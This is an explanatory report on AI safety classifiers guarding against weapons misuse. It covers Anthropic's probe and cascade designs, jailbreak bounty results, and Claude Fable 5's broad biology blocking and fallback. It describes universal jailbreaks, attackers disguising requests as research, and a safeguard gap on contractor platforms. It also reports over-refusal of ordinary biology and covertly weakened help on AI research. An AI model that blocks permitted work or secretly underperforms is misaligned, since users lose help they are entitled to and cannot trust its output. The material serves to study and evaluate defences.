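The first of the three changes was the exchange classifier, which judges a reply together with its request. It first checks the request alone. Then, as Claude writes, the classifier checks each new batch of tokens in the context of the request and the reply so far, and it can stop the reply at any point. It stores its processing of the earlier text so it doesn't have to reprocess that text with every batch.

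Cunningham and colleagues found that their standard input classifier also worked on whole exchanges without a new kind of training, so they used it for both sides and dropped the output classifier.

The drawback was that the classifiers needed about 50% more computation in total. A model the size of Claude Haiku 3.5 now had to read every reply as well as every request, whereas the old output classifier was a small model.

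### Sending only suspicious exchanges to the larger classifier

To reduce the cost, Cunningham and colleagues built a cascade. A small exchange classifier checks all traffic and sends suspicious exchanges to a larger one, which decides whether to block them. OpenAI's topic filter, by contrast, forwards anything about biology.

An earlier Anthropic study by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, gives a simple formula for the cost of such a system:

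average cost = cost of the first classifier + share passed on × cost of the second classifier

In the 2026 cascade, the small classifier cost about a third as much as the large one and passed on about 10% of traffic. If running the large classifier on one exchange costs 1 unit, the average cost is:

1/3 + 0.1 × 1 ≈ 0.43

The small classifier accounts for about 77% of that total, which matches the share that Cunningham and colleagues report. Sending fewer exchanges to the second stage could therefore save at most the remaining 23%. Saving more would require a first check that uses less compute.

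The complete system used 5.4 times less computation than the exchange classifier, but only part of that reduction came from the cascade. A newer model and a more efficient pipeline had already cut the computation for the large classifier alone to about a third.

As in OpenAI's system, a danger that the first stage misses never reaches the second. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues had warned that even a slightly weaker first stage could give attackers a significant advantage. In the 2026 system, the researchers set the small classifier's threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks in Anthropic's red-teaming data.

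### A probe that reuses Claude's own computation

The last change replaced the small classifier with a linear probe. At every token, the probe multiplies each of Claude's activations by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability that the exchange is harmful:

p_t = σ(W · ψ_t + b)

Here ψ_t is the list of activations at token t, and training sets the list of weights W and the constant b. The total inside the brackets, z_t, is the probe's raw score, which the function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) turns into a probability. A score of 0 becomes 50%, a score of 4 about 98% and a score of −4 about 2%.

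Claude computes its activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with Gemma 3, Google's family of openly available models. A probe on the 27-billion-parameter version would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate classifier made from the 4-billion-parameter version would need about 8 billion, or roughly 20,000 times as many.

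The probe reads activations from all of Claude's layers, the successive stages of its computation. Probes that read fewer layers let more attacks through.

**Averaging over neighbouring tokens.** A single odd token can produce a high score in a harmless reply. During training, Cunningham and colleagues therefore replace each score with the average of the last M scores:

z̄_t = (z_t + z_(t−1) + … + z_(t−M+1)) / M

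The probe averages its scores over a window of M = 16 tokens. Suppose, for illustration, that the window is four tokens long and the scores are −3, −3, 5 and −3. The 5 alone would mean a 99% probability of harm, but the average is −1, which means 27%. Scores of 3, 5, 4 and 4 average 4, so a consistently suspicious passage still gets about 98%. Much longer windows made the probe worse. On real traffic, the probe instead mixes each new score into a running average, which requires storing only one number.

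**Weighting the loss.** As in the first generation, each complete exchange in the training data has one label, which pulls the score of a shared harmless opening towards 50%. Suppose two replies begin with the same paragraph about how vaccines work. One continues with the history of vaccination, and the other with help that the rules prohibit.

To let the probe score the opening as harmless in both, Cunningham and colleagues give each position in an exchange of T tokens a weight that rises steeply with its averaged score:

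w_t = e^(z̄_t/τ) / (e^(z̄_M/τ) + … + e^(z̄_T/τ))

loss = w_M × L_BCE(y, σ(z̄_M)) + … + w_T × L_BCE(y, σ(z̄_T))

As in the first-generation loss, y is the label and L_BCE measures how wrong an estimate is. The constant τ controls how strongly the loss concentrates on the highest scores, and Cunningham and colleagues set it to 1. The sums start at M because earlier positions don't have a full window to average.

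To simplify the vaccine example, suppose each reply has just two positions, an opening and an ending. The probe already scores the harmful ending at 4 and the harmless one at −4. The table shows the total loss for both replies at different scores for their shared opening.

| Probability of harm given to the shared opening | Loss with equal weights | Loss with the new weights |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (score 0) | 0.71 | 0.71 |
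| About 2% (score −4) | 2.04 | 0.04 |

With equal weights, the probe gets a lower loss by scoring the opening at 50%, but with the new weights it gets a much lower loss by scoring the opening as harmless, because nearly all the weight in the harmful reply falls on the ending. The probe can't avoid the loss by scoring everything low, since the weights in each exchange always add up to 1.

The weights also penalise false positives heavily, which suits a system in which a single flag can stop the reply. If the probe is confident that one passage of a harmless reply is harmful, that passage gets most of the weight. In tests, averaging and weighting each reduced the number of successful attacks, and the two together worked better than either alone and better than the running-maximum loss from the first generation.

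### Combining the probe with a separate classifier

Cunningham and colleagues tested the probe on about 7,000 recorded exchanges from red teamers whose work they had not used for training. At a threshold that refused 0.1% of WildChat, the probe beat the cascade's small classifier and almost matched the large one. About 1.4% of attacks succeeded against it.

The probe and the large classifier also tended to make different mistakes. Their scores on the recorded attacks agreed less closely than the two separate classifiers' scores did, and averaging them stopped more attacks than either did alone. The researchers chose the best weighting on the same exchanges they used to measure it, which makes the result look slightly better than it is, but an equal weighting did nearly as well.

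Recorded attacks are an easy test for a probe because the attackers weren't trying to defeat it. Anthropic argues that internal activations are much harder to manipulate than text, but only people attacking the probe itself can test that. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues had raised the same concern about their earlier probes. Red teaming the finished system, which included the probe, is therefore more informative.

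In that system, which Anthropic calls production-grade, the probe checks every exchange while Claude writes. It passes about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier made from Claude Haiku 4.5, and the system combines their raw scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

For instance, with invented scores of 2 from the probe and −3 from the classifier, the final score is −0.25, or a probability of about 44%. Either score can therefore change the result the other would give alone. The system refused about 0.05% of traffic, so if all refusals came from exchanges the probe had sent to the classifier, it refused about one in 110 of those.

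### Four systems compared

Anthropic offered outsiders money to attack each of four systems. As in the 2025 demo, participants needed one strategy that worked on eight forbidden questions. Cunningham and colleagues count an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it gets the system to answer more than five of the questions with at least half the detail of an unrestricted model's answers.

| System | Relative computation | Refusals on production traffic | Serious weaknesses | Weaknesses per million attempts (95% interval) |
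|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100 | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 18.7 (10 to 32) |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 | 8.8 (1.1 to 32) |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 | 8.8 (2.9 to 21) |
| Production-grade system | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 | 5.1 (0.1 to 28) |

The saving in computation is the clearest result. The production-grade system needs about a fortieth of the computation of the exchange classifier, and 3.5% of what the previous generation's classifiers used. According to Anthropic, it adds roughly 1% to the computation needed to run Claude Opus 4.

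The evidence for greater robustness is weaker. The intervals in the last column are not in the paper but come from the standard method for counts of rare events. They overlap so much that a true rate of 15 per million would fit all four systems. If the production-grade system were no better than the previous generation, it would still do at least this well by chance about 15% of the time. For the exchange classifier, the chance is about 25%. Anthropic's statement that the exchange classifier cut successful jailbreaks "by more than half" is therefore based on finding two weaknesses when about four would be expected at the old rate.

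Together, the three newer systems had eight weaknesses in 993,000 attempts, less than half the old rate. Chance alone would produce a difference this large in the same direction about 4% or 5% of the time. This is reasonable evidence that judging requests and replies together helps, but it can't show which newer system is best.

The real uncertainty is greater because attempts aren't independent. Participants made 198,000 attempts on the production-grade system in an estimated 1,736 hours, or about one every 32 seconds. Each attempt is a single query, and one person may send thousands while developing a single idea. A few more or fewer skilled participants could change the count.

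The rules also changed between rounds. For the cascade and the production-grade system, Anthropic:

- replaced four of the eight questions and gave participants the old ones, with their marking schemes, for practice
- raised the maximum payment to $35,000 and added a bonus for more detailed answers
- paid more for attacks that worked on every question and less for those that worked on only some
- stopped charging attempts against participants' usage credits.

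The practice questions and higher payments probably made the later rounds harder for the classifiers. Free access could have lowered the published rate by encouraging casual attempts, which increase the total without finding anything. Cunningham and colleagues left out users with few refusals because they wanted to count only people who were really red teaming, but that filter depends partly on how often each system refuses. The fairest comparison is between the previous generation and the exchange classifier, which were tested under the same rules, although they protected different Claude models.

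The most serious attacks got the model to answer all eight questions at half detail. Four worked against the previous generation, taking participants an average of 27 hours by their own estimates. One worked against the exchange classifier, after 100 hours. None worked against the production-grade system, whose only serious weakness took 30 hours to find.

### Did refusals fall?

The production-grade system refused more queries than either the exchange classifier or the cascade. Its refusal rate was 0.050%, or one query in 2,000, about 39% higher than the cascade's. Cunningham and colleagues consider this acceptable given the savings. The increase may partly reflect differences in traffic, since the systems ran at different times and on different models.

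Anthropic nevertheless advertises an 87% drop, from the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues reported for the chemical-weapons version in 2025 to 0.05%. From the 0.073% in the table, the drop is just under a third.

Both older figures describe "first-generation" classifiers, but they measure different things. Claude's refusal rate rose by 0.38 percentage points when Sharma and colleagues added the classifiers. The 0.073% is the share of all queries that a later system refused during its first week on real traffic. It used the same design but had a smaller output classifier, different thresholds and rules covering all CBRN weapons instead of only chemical ones. The difference between 0.38 and 0.073 therefore doesn't show that the old classifiers improved fivefold.

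The new figure comes from a month-long shadow deployment, in which a system runs on real traffic without affecting users. The rate could be somewhat higher in live use, because someone who gets a refusal may rephrase the question and be refused again.

We can infer little from these averages about scientists' requests. When thresholds were set so that each refused the same share of WildChat, the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did. Cunningham and colleagues give no figures for this, for either the probe or the production-grade system. The separate classifier can correct some of the probe's mistakes, but the probe has slightly more than half the weight in the final score.

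Improving the defences can also increase false positives. In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic trained a classifier on variations of known attacks, which reduced the success rate of later attacks from 11% to 0.53%, but false positives on graduate-level biology questions rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. Anthropic thought that more examples of harmless advanced biology could probably fix this.

### What happened outside the bounty

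In the bounty, nobody found an attack on the cascade that got answers to all eight questions in as much detail as an unrestricted model would give. Expert red teamers outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for it, although they needed substantial effort and automated tools. Cunningham and colleagues mention this only in a footnote, and they don't say whether the same experts tried the production-grade system. The result that nobody found a universal jailbreak in the production-grade system therefore applies only to the participants in that round.

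That fits what government testers have found. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says the institute found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested. It also reports that finding one for biological misuse took an expert about 40 times as long in one leading system as in another released six months earlier. The report doesn't name the two systems, so the improvement can't be credited to Anthropic's classifiers, but it supports the more modest goal of making attacks take a lot of time and effort.

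By February 2026, Anthropic's bounty was paying up to $45,000 for a new universal jailbreak and averaged more than 100 participants a month. Anthropic knew of no universal jailbreak that had circulated publicly since the classifiers launched in May 2025. It had learned of some privately, through the bounty and outside testers, and had fixed all but the most recent.

Those repairs took longer than Anthropic had hoped. In the 2025 experiment, the company could train a new classifier in 30 to 40 minutes and evaluate it in another hour or two. Training is evidently only a small part of a repair, which may also require design changes and checks to make sure the fix doesn't make things worse for legitimate users.

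A larger failure became public in August 2026. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic disclosed in its next Risk Report that the classifiers had never run on the platforms where contractors give feedback on Claude's answers. The gap lasted from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges, none of which went to the usual review.

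Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 search for harmful biology in everything the contractors had written. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, of which 757 came from the company's own teams and 378 from red teaming. Staff read the remaining 62, plus 30 of the red-teaming transcripts, and found a few possibly dual-use conversations but no clear misuse. How reassuring this is depends on how many harmful conversations Sonnet 5 missed, which The Next Web does not report.

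In January 2026, while the gap was still open, Cunningham and colleagues wrote that even perfect classifiers become ineffective when the surrounding software or its settings are wrong. The published refusal rates and bounty results cover only traffic that the classifiers ran on. After finding the gap, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk its models had posed in February from "very low" to "low" and said it now considered other, similar problems more likely.

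## Claude Fable 5's biology classifier: blocking widely, then narrowing

The classifiers that Anthropic described in January 2026 refused about one query in 2,000. On June 9, 2026, the company released Claude Fable 5 with a biology classifier that blocked almost all biology questions, knowing that it would wrongly flag a great many requests. The next two months provide the clearest public record of the harm false positives cause.

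### Why Anthropic blocked so much

Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which has looser safeguards. According to HLTH (2026), a health-industry outlet, only selected biology researchers and the members of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's cyberdefence programme, could use Mythos 5, while everyone else got Fable 5.

Before the release, Anthropic treated the model as capable of helping people make known chemical and biological weapons. It judged the model fell short of the next level, which covers new kinds of weapon, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

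Attackers with training and a laboratory are hard for a classifier to detect because they can ask mostly what other scientists ask, while a novice who wants a weapon may ask for things that no student or vaccine researcher would need. A classifier meant to stop trained attackers therefore has to flag a good deal of ordinary advanced biology.

Fable 5 wouldn't discuss even school biology because Anthropic didn't yet have a precise classifier. The company says that waiting until it had made much more progress on one would have delayed general release "by weeks or months". Using a crude classifier let people in other fields start using the model at once. Anthropic expected this to frustrate legitimate biology users but accepted that because it thought misuse could be catastrophic.

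The estimate of the delay looks about right. The revised classifier arrived on August 6, 58 days after the launch, although a US export-control directive took Fable 5 offline for part of that time. Supporting a live product may have slowed the work, though users' complaints may also have helped speed it up.

In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 The System Card*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz defends the decision. He points out that the realistic alternative to Fable 5 was Opus, Anthropic's next most capable line of models, so someone whom the safeguards send back to Opus 5% of the time is still better off than someone who has only Opus. This argument is convincing for most users. At launch, Fable 5 was almost no use to biologists in their own field, but delaying the release would not have helped them either. The comparison leaves out the interruptions, which could also affect a biologist using Fable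 5 for something else.

### Fallback instead of refusal

When the classifier flagged a request to Fable 5, the system fell back to a less capable model instead of simply refusing. That model was Opus 4.8 at launch and Opus 5 by August. Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* explains how this works in the company's apps. The system reruns the flagged request on Opus in the same conversation, shows a notice and labels the answer with the model's name. The conversation stays with Opus until the user switches back. Even after the switch, the flagged request is still part of the conversation and can trigger the classifier again.

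The classifier also checks everything the model reads, including files, search results and stored memories, so users can trigger it without typing anything about biology.

A false positive harms the user less when the system falls back to a weaker model than when it refuses, because the user still gets an answer. On an elementary question, that answer is probably just as good. A company that uses fallback can therefore set a lower threshold than one that refuses outright.

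In advanced research, by contrast, the capability gap between the two models matters. Falling back to the weaker model protects the public only to the extent that it is less useful for making a weapon, and legitimate researchers often lose that same extra capability.

Developers who build on Claude have to set up the fallback themselves, and anyone who turns off automatic switching gets a paused conversation instead. If the request does go to Opus, Opus's own safeguards can block it again. A false positive can also cost money, because Anthropic charges for biology requests that it blocks before any output appears. Anthropic says charging for these requests disrupts coordinated attacks on the safeguards. It also says biology is among the categories with its lowest false-positive rates as of September 2026, but it doesn't publish the rates.

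Users could see when a biology fallback had happened. But *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported that the model also gave deliberately weakened help with some AI research without disclosing this. Anthropic apologised and dropped the secrecy within about a day. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduced the company's explanation that people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time, while a hidden one can have a narrower target. If the same holds for biology, the decision to be open with users may partly explain why the first classifier was so broad.

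### What users met

Anthropic said in its launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), that it had tuned the safeguards conservatively and that they triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the safeguards covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to extract the model's capabilities.

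That figure is an average over all traffic, so it is a poor measure of the effect on biologists. It also can't be compared directly with the earlier rate of one query in 2,000, because a single session may contain hundreds of queries.

Users soon found that few biology questions got through the classifier. According to The News International's *Why Anthropic’s Mythos-class Claude Fable 5 refuses to answer basic biology questions* (2026), one user who asked whether the mitochondria are the powerhouse of the cell received a notice that the safeguards covered "most cybersecurity or biology topics" and might flag harmless messages, along with a suggestion to use Opus 4.8. Business Insider got similar responses to several questions about cancer.

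The blocking became a running joke. The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’* quotes an observer who said, even after the August revision, that Fable 5 "still refuses to answer how babies are made". It also mentions a complaint that the safeguards had stopped some users' sessions partway through a task.

Dianne Na Penn, one of Anthropic's heads of product management, told Goldman that the company knew the classifier would block some benign requests at first. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who had joined Anthropic the month before, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

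Stories like these show that the errors happened but not how common they were, because people post the blocked question about mitochondria and not the one that Fable 5 answered.

### A test with 120 exam questions

*Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, a short independent study, tried to measure how often the classifier flags harmless questions. The tester took the first 15 multiple-choice questions in each of eight subjects from MMLU, an academic test, and put each one to Fable 5 in a separate session, then did the same with Opus 4.8.

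| Subject | Reason for including it | Questions Fable 5 blocked, of 15 |
|---|---|---|
| High-school mathematics | No plausible danger | 0 |
| Philosophy | No plausible danger | 0 |
| Econometrics | No plausible danger | 0 |
| High-school biology | Ordinary coursework close to a restricted field | 15 |
| College chemistry | Ordinary coursework close to a restricted field | 9 |
| College medicine | Ordinary coursework close to a restricted field | 8 |
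| Virology | Subject the safeguards target | 11 |
| Computer security | Subject the safeguards target | 0 |

Fable 5 blocked 43 of the 120 questions, or 36%. Opus 4.8 answered all of them, so the wording of the questions and the software that sent them are unlikely to have caused the blocks.

The 36% is the least informative number in the study because it depends on which subjects were tested. Excluding mathematics, philosophy, econometrics and computer security raises the share to 43 of 60, or 72%, and a test of only high-school biology would have given 100%.

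The results for single subjects are more useful, even with only 15 questions in each. The classifier blocked all 15 high-school biology questions, which would happen less than 5% of the time if its true block rate for questions like these were below about 82%. It blocked 60% of the college chemistry questions. A year earlier, Sharma and colleagues' classifiers, which covered only chemical weapons, had wrongly blocked 1.5% of MMLU's chemistry questions.

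The study emphasizes that the classifier blocked high-school biology more often than virology. This result is striking but weakly supported. If the classifier treated the two subjects identically, a gap of at least four questions out of 15 in either direction would still appear about 10% of the time, given the same total number of blocks. The safer conclusion is that the classifier was no more lenient with high-school biology than with virology.

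All 43 blocks were false positives in the ordinary sense, because the questions come from a public exam and none is dangerous. But Anthropic had set out to block nearly all biology. Under that policy, blocking high-school biology was correct, and the errors were the four virology questions that the classifier let through. The study included virology as a subject where flags were expected.

The study is also unsigned and small, and it used the first questions in each subject instead of a random selection. It asked for single-letter answers, which real users rarely do. The results cover only one configuration, apparently the launch version. The study warns at the outset that Anthropic could retune the classifier at any time, and the August revision has since made its figures out of date.

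The tester used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, where a blocked question produced an error message about an apparent violation of the company's usage policy instead of an answer from Opus. The stories from the apps don't show this problem. When several AI agents share a job, one such error can stop the whole job, so a false positive there is more than a minor annoyance, even on a question about giraffes and natural selection, which was one of the 15.

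### The August revision

The revision took several weeks. Anthropic first rewrote the classifier's constitution to specify in detail which benign uses to allow. That fits Sharma and colleagues' 2025 study, in which a better description of harmless content made classifiers more accurate. A rule that covers biology in general doesn't distinguish a blood test from a virus experiment.

Experts inside and outside the company then commented on the new rules. Their comments matter most for the part of the constitution that covers harmless requests, because a safety team can list school topics without help but is less likely to know what a doctor or laboratory technician routinely asks. Anthropic doesn't name the experts or say what they changed.

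The company then generated new training data from the revised constitution and retrained the classifier. Finally, it verified that the new version would "still generally trigger" on harmful content and dual-use research while letting more benign requests through. "Generally" is a vague description of a weapons safeguard's most important property, and the company gives no figure to clarify it.

The revised classifier lets Fable 5 answer many more everyday questions about health and education, such as what a lab result or a symptom means. It also lets the model give doctors and nurses more help with clinical tasks.

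Anthropic places biology requests on a spectrum from clearly benign to clearly harmful, with dual-use research in between. The classifier's boundary is somewhat on the benign side of dual-use research, and the safety margin is the range between the two. Requests in this margin still trigger a fallback, although they are very likely benign.

At launch, the margin covered a large part of ordinary biology. The revision moved the boundary much closer to dual-use research. Anthropic says this was possible because the classifier had become better at telling benign requests from dual-use ones. A company can also move the boundary by raising the threshold without improving the classifier, and users would notice much the same drop in fallbacks.

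### What a fall of 85% can show

In Anthropic's testing, the revised classifier reduced biology-related fallbacks across the company's products by about 85%. Anthropic did not publish a miss rate for either the old or the new classifier.

The 85% fall in flagged requests is almost no evidence of whether the change is safe, because it would be nearly the same if the new classifier missed every dangerous request. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the old classifier flagged 100,000 biology requests, ten of them from people working on weapons, and that the new one flags 15,000. If the 15,000 include all ten, the fall is 85%. If the new classifier misses all ten and nothing else changes, it flags 14,990 and the fall is 85.01%.

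The figure is much better evidence about the launch. If the new classifier's releases were all correct, at least 85% of the biology fallbacks in June and July were unnecessary by Anthropic's later standard, and the launch classifier's precision was at most about 15%.

Fallbacks can also drop because a company decides to allow more kinds of requests, even if its classifier makes just as many errors. Anthropic made such a change in cybersecurity a month later. *Made with Fable 5.1*, its announcement of the next version, reported about 60% fewer interventions from cybersecurity safeguards per Claude Code session, partly because Fable 5.1 was now allowed to look for software vulnerabilities. Blocking those requests had been correct under the old policy, so that part of the drop doesn't reflect fewer errors.

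The same announcement describes the biology result differently. In August, the 85% referred to all biology-related fallbacks, but in September it referred to benign requests about elementary biology and medicine. Both can be true only if fallbacks on other biology requests also fell by about 85% or made up very little of the total. Such a fall seems unlikely, since Anthropic was still sending research questions to Opus. Other requests could have made up very little of the total, because students and patients surely outnumber virologists. In that case, the 85% would be almost no evidence of how fallbacks changed for scientists.

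A convincing account of the revision would also need to include the share of expert-written dangerous requests that each version catches and the share of working biologists' harmless requests that each version blocks. OpenAI has published figures roughly like the first for its own monitor.

### Who has to prove what

The best-known complaint from a scientist was *Anthropic, please don't ruin bio for everyone*, a guest post by an anonymous biologist that appeared in June on the blog of a writer known as Cremieux. The biologist feared that governments might require every new model to have safeguards like Fable 5's, and that people would then be unable to ask about their own health or their undergraduate courses.

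The biologist mainly argues that all technology is dual-use, so calling AI dual-use is no argument for restricting it. In the biologist's view, anyone who wants restrictions has to show that AI does unusually more harm than good compared with other technologies, and Anthropic has offered a vivid scenario instead of the data it should have provided. The essay applies this standard mostly to government regulation. A company needs less justification for limiting its own product than a state does for limiting everyone's, but the biologist also thinks that evidence used to justify "onerous safety blocks" should meet a high standard.

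Outsiders can't tell whether it does. Anthropic reports results from tests of virology tasks and several other biological skills, but the biologist could not inspect the questions, the settings in which the model worked or the grading. The essay also questions how a multiple-choice virology exam relates to the risk of a weapon.

The biologist instead examined BioMysteryBench, a biology test that Anthropic does make available, and reported several mistakes. One question was about which human organ a dataset came from, although the genes were from mice. The answer to another depended on a convention the question didn't specify. The biologist found these within an hour, did not check every question and acknowledges that some of the criticisms may be wrong. Errors in a data analysis test are weak evidence about the quality of the separate, unpublished weapons tests, but they make it harder to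 trust those tests without seeing them.

Another argument is that biology is held back by slow experiments and the complexity of living systems, rather than by a lack of intelligence. Even a brilliant model therefore can't reason its way to a new drug, or by implication to a new weapon. Anthropic's results with Mythos 5.1 weaken this argument somewhat, because a model that needs fewer attempts also needs fewer experiments. Outside laboratories found that nearly half of the proteins it designed to attach to a given target worked, across 12 targets, while Anthropic puts the usual rate at 10% to 15%. Still, designing these proteins is one early step in making a drug, and the results don't show that a model could shorten the path to a weapon by the same amount. If experiments are the real bottleneck, scientists also lose less when they have to use Opus, which is awkward for the argument's author.

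Anthropic makes the opposing case in its August post, though it doesn't answer the essay directly. The company says its assessments show Fable 5 could give a malicious actor capabilities "they could not find anywhere else". It cites the US intelligence community, which said in its 2026 threat assessment that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes. It adds that sophisticated actors know how to make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research, so a classifier can't rely on a request looking sinister.

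A rough calculation shows where the two sides differ. Let p be the probability that a request belongs to a weapons project. Let H be the extra harm that Fable 5's answer would then do compared with the fallback model's, and let B be the extra benefit that it would bring to a legitimate user. Blocking is worthwhile when:

p × H > (1 − p) × B

Suppose that one virology request in 100,000 belongs to a weapons project. Fable 5 should then block virology if H is a million times B, but answer if H is only a thousand times B. No one knows p or H nearly this accurately, so the two sides could agree on what a request means and still disagree about whether to block it.

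Anthropic's point about disguise concerns p, because if attackers can imitate researchers, reading the text more carefully won't bring p close to zero for any advanced question. The biologist's point about proof concerns H. Neither point supports blocking a question about mitochondria, where H is practically zero whoever asks. Anthropic defends those blocks only on the grounds that accepting them let it launch early.

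The biologist has a strong case for outside scrutiny. Publishing a full set of weapons tests would be reckless, but independent specialists could examine them in private, as government testers already did with Anthropic's classifiers. In MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, outside reviewers encouraged Anthropic to develop new tests with third parties, run more evaluations with human participants and commission independent risk assessments. Those steps would help whether the current risk estimate is too high or too low.

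### The researchers Anthropic cut off

In September 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had blocked several users that year whose activity looked close to weapons research. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research*, which draws on a New York Times report, describes researchers who used Claude from regions where Anthropic doesn't offer it and hid the purpose of their work. One asked for help with a grant proposal to modify the chikungunya virus. Some requests came through a platform that served many life scientists, including virologists with links to civilian and military institutions.

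Anthropic never established what these people intended. Such research can have legitimate purposes, and scientists in an unsupported country might hide their location just to use the product. The company closed the accounts because the users combined sensitive research with concealment.

The cases support Anthropic's claim that people disguise biological work to get past its safeguards. They don't show that any of that work was for a weapon, or prove that a classifier caught an attacker. They give only limited support to blocking whole fields of biology. Much of the evidence came from how people reached Claude and what they did over time, which isn't available to a classifier that reads only one conversation. But investigations take time, and a classifier can withhold the answer in the meantime.

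### Verified scientists and everyone else

After the August revision, Fable 5 still sent requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to Opus 5. Anthropic said the model was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. *Claude accelerates protein design*, from the same month, presented laboratory work done with Mythos and Opus models and acknowledged that Anthropic's most capable model blocked life-science research tasks. Most scientists therefore could not try to reproduce the results with the same model.

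Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives vetted professionals access to Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with more permissive biology safeguards. Like OpenAI's trusted access scheme, it relies on checking who the user is. Safeguards outside biology stay in place.

Anthropic developed the programme with the US government. When Mythos 5.1 came out in September, the company had enrolled the first participants, but only some US organisations could use the model. Anthropic said it was working with the government to extend access to more organisations in the US and abroad.

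At least some of the people involved in the September cases seem to have been working scientists, so a degree or a university address would not have distinguished them from other applicants. Vetting therefore has to cover the institution, the project and who controls the results, as well as the applicant's credentials.

On November 9, Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, again one model with two sets of safeguards. According to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), organisations doing beneficial biomedical research can apply for Mythos through the recently expanded programme. They have to accept conditions on their data. The product page, *Claude Mythos 5.2*, states that Anthropic keeps data from Mythos models for 30 days by default for safety monitoring. Some cybersecurity customers can keep an existing exemption for now, but the page mentions none for life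 scientists. A drug company with unpublished molecules might well hesitate to accept these terms.

For everyone else, little had changed since August. The help page for Fable 5.2 says that "a large fraction" of dual-use biology requests still fall back, including those about virology, toxicology, drug design and molecular design. It advises against using Fable models for professional biology research. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* says that teams can apply for verification if their legitimate work suffers.

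Fable's safeguards affect some scientists much more than others. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific research tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%, and Anthropic attributes the difference to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervened. A loss of 0.7 percentage points is small for scientists in general, but a toxicologist may be unable to use the model for most of a working day.

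Fallback may become harder to maintain because it depends on a model that is good enough to satisfy users but too weak to help an attacker much, and the ordinary models keep improving. On a protein-design test, Opus 5.5 without safeguards scored 82.6%, ahead of Mythos 5.1's 79.1% and close to Mythos 5.2's 85.1%. This suggests that a skilled user sent to Opus 5.5 would lose little capability in at least one restricted field, although protein design is not a measure of weapons risk. Fable 5.2 still sends flagged biology requests to the older Opus 5. Anthropic doesn't explain why, but a shrinking gap between its best models would be a good reason.

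## Open classifiers and an expert-written public test

Outsiders can't download the classifiers that guard Claude or ChatGPT, and most of the performance figures come from the companies that built them. Three public projects make parts of the approach easier to check. OpenAI and a small company called Astroware AI have each released open-weight classifiers, which anyone can download and run. SecureBio has written a test of refusals in biology and publishes the scores of the models it tests.

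### A classifier that reads the rules each time

OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard in October 2025 in two sizes, 120b and 20b. A developer writes a policy in ordinary language and submits it with each text to be classified. The model reasons about how the policy applies and then gives a label. Most trained classifiers instead learn their rules from labelled examples, without being given the written policy.

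The main advantage of a written policy is that a developer can change the rules by editing a document. A classifier that learned its rules from training has to be retrained, and Anthropic's revision of Fable 5's biology classifier took several weeks. A specialist who notices a gap in a written policy could in principle fix it the same day, though someone would still have to check that the new wording hadn't changed the labels on other cases.

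The developer can also read the model's reasoning, which helps a specialist see why it flagged a harmless question. However, OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) warns that this reasoning can include invented content, even about the policy the model is supposed to interpret. A sensible explanation therefore doesn't prove that the model applied the policy.

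OpenAI names two limitations. Classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality labelled examples can still be more accurate, and OpenAI suggests that training one may be worth the time for more complex risks. Reasoning also takes too much time and computation to run on everything. OpenAI uses a similar model internally, called Safety Reasoner. As in its biology monitor, smaller, faster classifiers select what Safety Reasoner examines. In some cases it runs in the background so that the user doesn't have to wait.

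Weapons questions are surely among the more complex risks. A biologist may recognise a worrying request without being able to state a rule that covers it, and a labelled example can record that judgement when a written policy can't. But tens of thousands of labels from weapons specialists would be very hard to get; the nuclear agency and Anthropic worked with hundreds of test prompts. When a language model writes the examples from the rules, as in Anthropic's method, the labels add little expert judgement to those rules. Much of the benefit of training is then a smaller, faster classifier.

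OpenAI's own tests provide little evidence about how well the models handle weapons. In the hardest test, the model received several policies at once and scored a point only if its labels were right under all of them. The larger version scored 46.3% and the smaller one 43.6%, compared with 52.2% for Safety Reasoner and 43.2% for GPT-5's reasoning model. These scores understate accuracy on individual policies. OpenAI doesn't give the number of policies per case, but if there were five and the errors were independent, 46.3% would mean about 86% accuracy on each policy. With ten policies, it would mean about 93%.

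On two public sets of moderation examples, both versions had F1 scores of about 80% or slightly more. F1 combines precision and recall into one number, which is high only when both are high:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

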